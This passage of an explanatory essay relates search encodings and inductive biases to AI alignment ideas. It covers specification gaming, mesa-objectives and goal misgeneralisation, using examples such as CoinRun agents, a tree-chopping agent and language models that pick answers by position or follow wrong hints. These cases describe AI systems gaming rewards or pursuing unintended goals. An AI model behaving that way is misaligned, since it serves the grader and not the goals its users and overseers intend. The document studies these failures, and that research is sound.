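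The reply has sound mathematics behind it. Let X be the set of all candidates and S the part of it that an encoding can express. Define a penalty c(x) that is 0 if x is in S and infinite if it is not. Then

the best f(x) over x in S = the best f(x) − c(x) over x in X

A limit on the search space is therefore equivalent to an infinite penalty on everything outside it. Limiting each of 26 circles to a radius of at most 0.1 gives the same best packing as allowing any radius and penalising larger circles infinitely. Klemm and colleagues likewise assign an infinite penalty to bit strings that don't represent a valid trip. If the scores have a known range, any penalty larger than that range is enough.

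Softer preferences also translate. Suppose a search draws genotypes at random and accepts each one with a probability proportional to e^f(x), where x is the phenotype. If P(x) is the phenotype's frequency, the chance that the search returns x is proportional to

P(x) × e^f(x) = e^(f(x) + log P(x))

The encoding in effect adds log P(x) to the score. Bayesian statistics has the same structure, where P(x) is the prior probability of a hypothesis x and f(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x gives to the data.

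In the biomorph contest, the common shape had about 16 times as many genotypes as the rare one. The natural logarithm of 16 is about 2.8, so in this simple search the rare shape would need a score 2.8 points higher to have an even chance. Under simplicity bias, the upper bound on log P(x) falls as a shape gets more complex, so the added term works like a penalty on complexity. The odds rule for competing mutations can be rewritten with an added term in the same way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

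### Where the translation fails

Some effects of operators have no equivalent penalty. In Klemm and colleagues' example of a trap, r, s and t have scores of 2, 3 and 1, and lower is better. A search that never accepts a worse score stays at r or t if it starts there. No penalties added to the scores of r and t could make a perfect optimiser behave in the same way.

1. The run that ends at r requires 2 + c(r) < 1 + c(t).
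2. The run that ends at t requires 1 + c(t) < 2 + c(r).

These contradict each other, so no penalty on the candidates can reproduce both runs.

Delays cause a similar problem. When 15 was the best number, about two thirds of the binary runs had reached it after 2,000 generations, and the rest would have done so eventually. A penalty on 15 that matched the results at 2,000 generations would be too large later. No bonus could have cancelled the wait for the rare biomorph either.

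The defender could let the extra term depend on the starting point, the budget and the random numbers as well. A suitable term would then always exist, because it could give a score of 1 to whatever the search returned and 0 to everything else, but this makes the reply empty. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is "neither interesting nor useful". Silver and colleagues likewise accept that for any behaviour there is a reward that fits it, and they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger.

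An extra term explains something only if it stays the same when the written objective changes. Some terms pass this test. Daida and Hilss predicted the shapes of programs evolved for four different objectives from a model with no objective. The encoding that Gaier and colleagues learned still favoured similar joint angles after the objective stopped rewarding them.

Even these terms are harder to inspect than written ones. A user can read a penalty on program size, calculate it for any program and argue about how large it should be. To find the frequency of every biomorph, Martin and colleagues had to draw all 46 million genotypes, and nobody could do the same for Thompson's chip. Sampling reveals only the common phenotypes, so a user may not suspect a preference until a result goes wrong.

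The remedy for a hidden preference is to write it down. Thompson planned to test each circuit on several chips, which would make working across chips part of the objective. A grammar in program synthesis explicitly specifies which programs are allowed, but not which of them a search will find first.

The reply is right about the best possible solution, since every limit on the space could have been part of the objective. But it does not show that the written objective settles what a real search finds. If the encoding is part of the specification, as the reply implies, then a user who has written only the objective has not finished specifying the task.

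### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have their own vocabulary for these gaps. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team distinguished three kinds of specification. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, restate them as three objectives:

- The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, or their wishes.
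- The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system, or the blueprint.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* uses nearly the same three levels. When the blueprint does not match the wishes, the result can be specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. GenProg's deletions fit this description. When the behaviour does not match the blueprint, the mismatch is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen in one system.

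Encodings can widen either gap, although they have no level of their own in this scheme. Thompson's formula was an adequate blueprint for clocked circuits but became inadequate when he removed the clock. An encoding can also influence which of several equally good solutions a search returns, and so how the system behaves in situations the blueprint doesn't cover.

Hubinger and colleagues analyse a special case of the gap between blueprint and behaviour, in which training produces a system that itself searches for good actions. The training process then has a base objective, O_base, and the trained system has an objective of its own, O_mesa. If θ stands for the system's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, then

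θ* = the θ that maximises the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximises the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ)

Training judges the policy only by O_base, the objective the programmers write, so any inner objective, O_mesa, that leads to a high-scoring policy can result. Suppose a system learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. An inner objective of reaching red things earns as much as one of reaching doors. The two lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors or other red objects.

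Hubinger and colleagues then ask what determines the inner objective, and several of their answers are familiar from evolutionary computation. They note that nearly all training methods, like genetic algorithms, search locally, so they can reach a solution only along a path on which the score rises more or less steadily. A preference for simple solutions, they say, can come from an explicit penalty or constraint, or from an implicit bias of the network's architecture. They also compare direct and indirect encodings. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this "information funnel" favours designs with short descriptions, whereas deep learning adjusts each weight directly and has no such funnel.

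Their paper is theoretical. They present the comparison with evolution as an analogy that would not hold up under intense scrutiny, and they did not think the systems of 2019 had dangerous objectives of this kind.

### A correct objective and a wrong goal

Shah and colleagues drop the assumption that the trained system internally searches or represents a goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a system could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. They stress that this can happen even when the feedback during training is entirely correct, because more than one solution scores well on it, and inductive biases or chance determine which one training produces.

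One of their examples uses a plain search, with no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for three weights that predict her past choices, one each for cost, number of stops and night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the search happens to return 1, −5 and 2.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
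| Past choice 1: Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Past choice 2: Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Alternative | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Alternative | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's pick highest each time, so both predict her choices perfectly. Now suppose she has to choose between two nonstop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. Alice's weights give them −4 and −11, while the learned weights give them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

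The written objective, accuracy on past choices, was correct, and the search maximised it. An encoding that allowed only negative weights would have prevented this mistake, because the daytime flight is cheaper and no worse in any other respect. But that encoding would fail a user who preferred to fly at night.

More varied training can also help. Shah and colleagues repeated an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. An agent trained on the standard levels, where the coin is always at the far right, runs to the right-hand end and typically ignores a coin in the middle. When the researchers kept the same reward but placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

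Silver and colleagues favour agents that never stop learning, so the reward would eventually score every new situation they meet. Shah and colleagues tested such an agent, rewarding it for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent chopped so badly that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In other runs, trees could not grow back once all were gone, and the agent still cut them all down. Continued learning corrects such behaviour only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

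Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples show that the problem is possible but not how common it is. The theory also doesn't predict which high-scoring solutions will appear.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. No amount of further training in that environment can separate the two objectives. If the grader is always right in training, "do the task" and "do what the grader rewards" are ambiguous in this sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes the related point that tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function.

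*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the reward the same and varies how a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze. All the training methods scored well on levels where going to the corner also led to the cheese. On levels that separate the two goals, performance depended on the training method and the mixture of training levels. Mice that missed the cheese often still reached the corner, so they had learned to navigate. Minimising regret gives more weight to levels where the agent falls furthest short, so the methods differ in their overall training objective as well as in how they search, even though the reward for cheese is the same.

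In the most systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The training reward did not constrain these choices.

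The agents' choices were not random, since a single preference score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to prefer a cross of another colour to a red ring. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

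The last written objective therefore did not settle what the agents would pursue in new mazes, but their preferences still had a regular structure. Brown and Young link the preference for shape to earlier findings about this type of neural network, but they did not try other networks, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Their simple model of how a few preferences change during training predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training history that they had not used to fit it.

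Similar problems occur in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by position. Choosing by position and working out the answer both earned full reward, so the objective could not separate them.

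*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment in which the objective could distinguish working out an answer from following a hint. A small language model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints that are right half the time earns 50% of the maximum reward and guessing earns 25%, but working out the answers would earn 100%.

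The reward therefore ranked doing the arithmetic above following the hint. The run lasted only 100 updates and the model had just half a billion weights, so copying the hint was probably much easier to learn than arithmetic. Since the objective already scored the right solution highest, reaching it would have required only a search that could find it.
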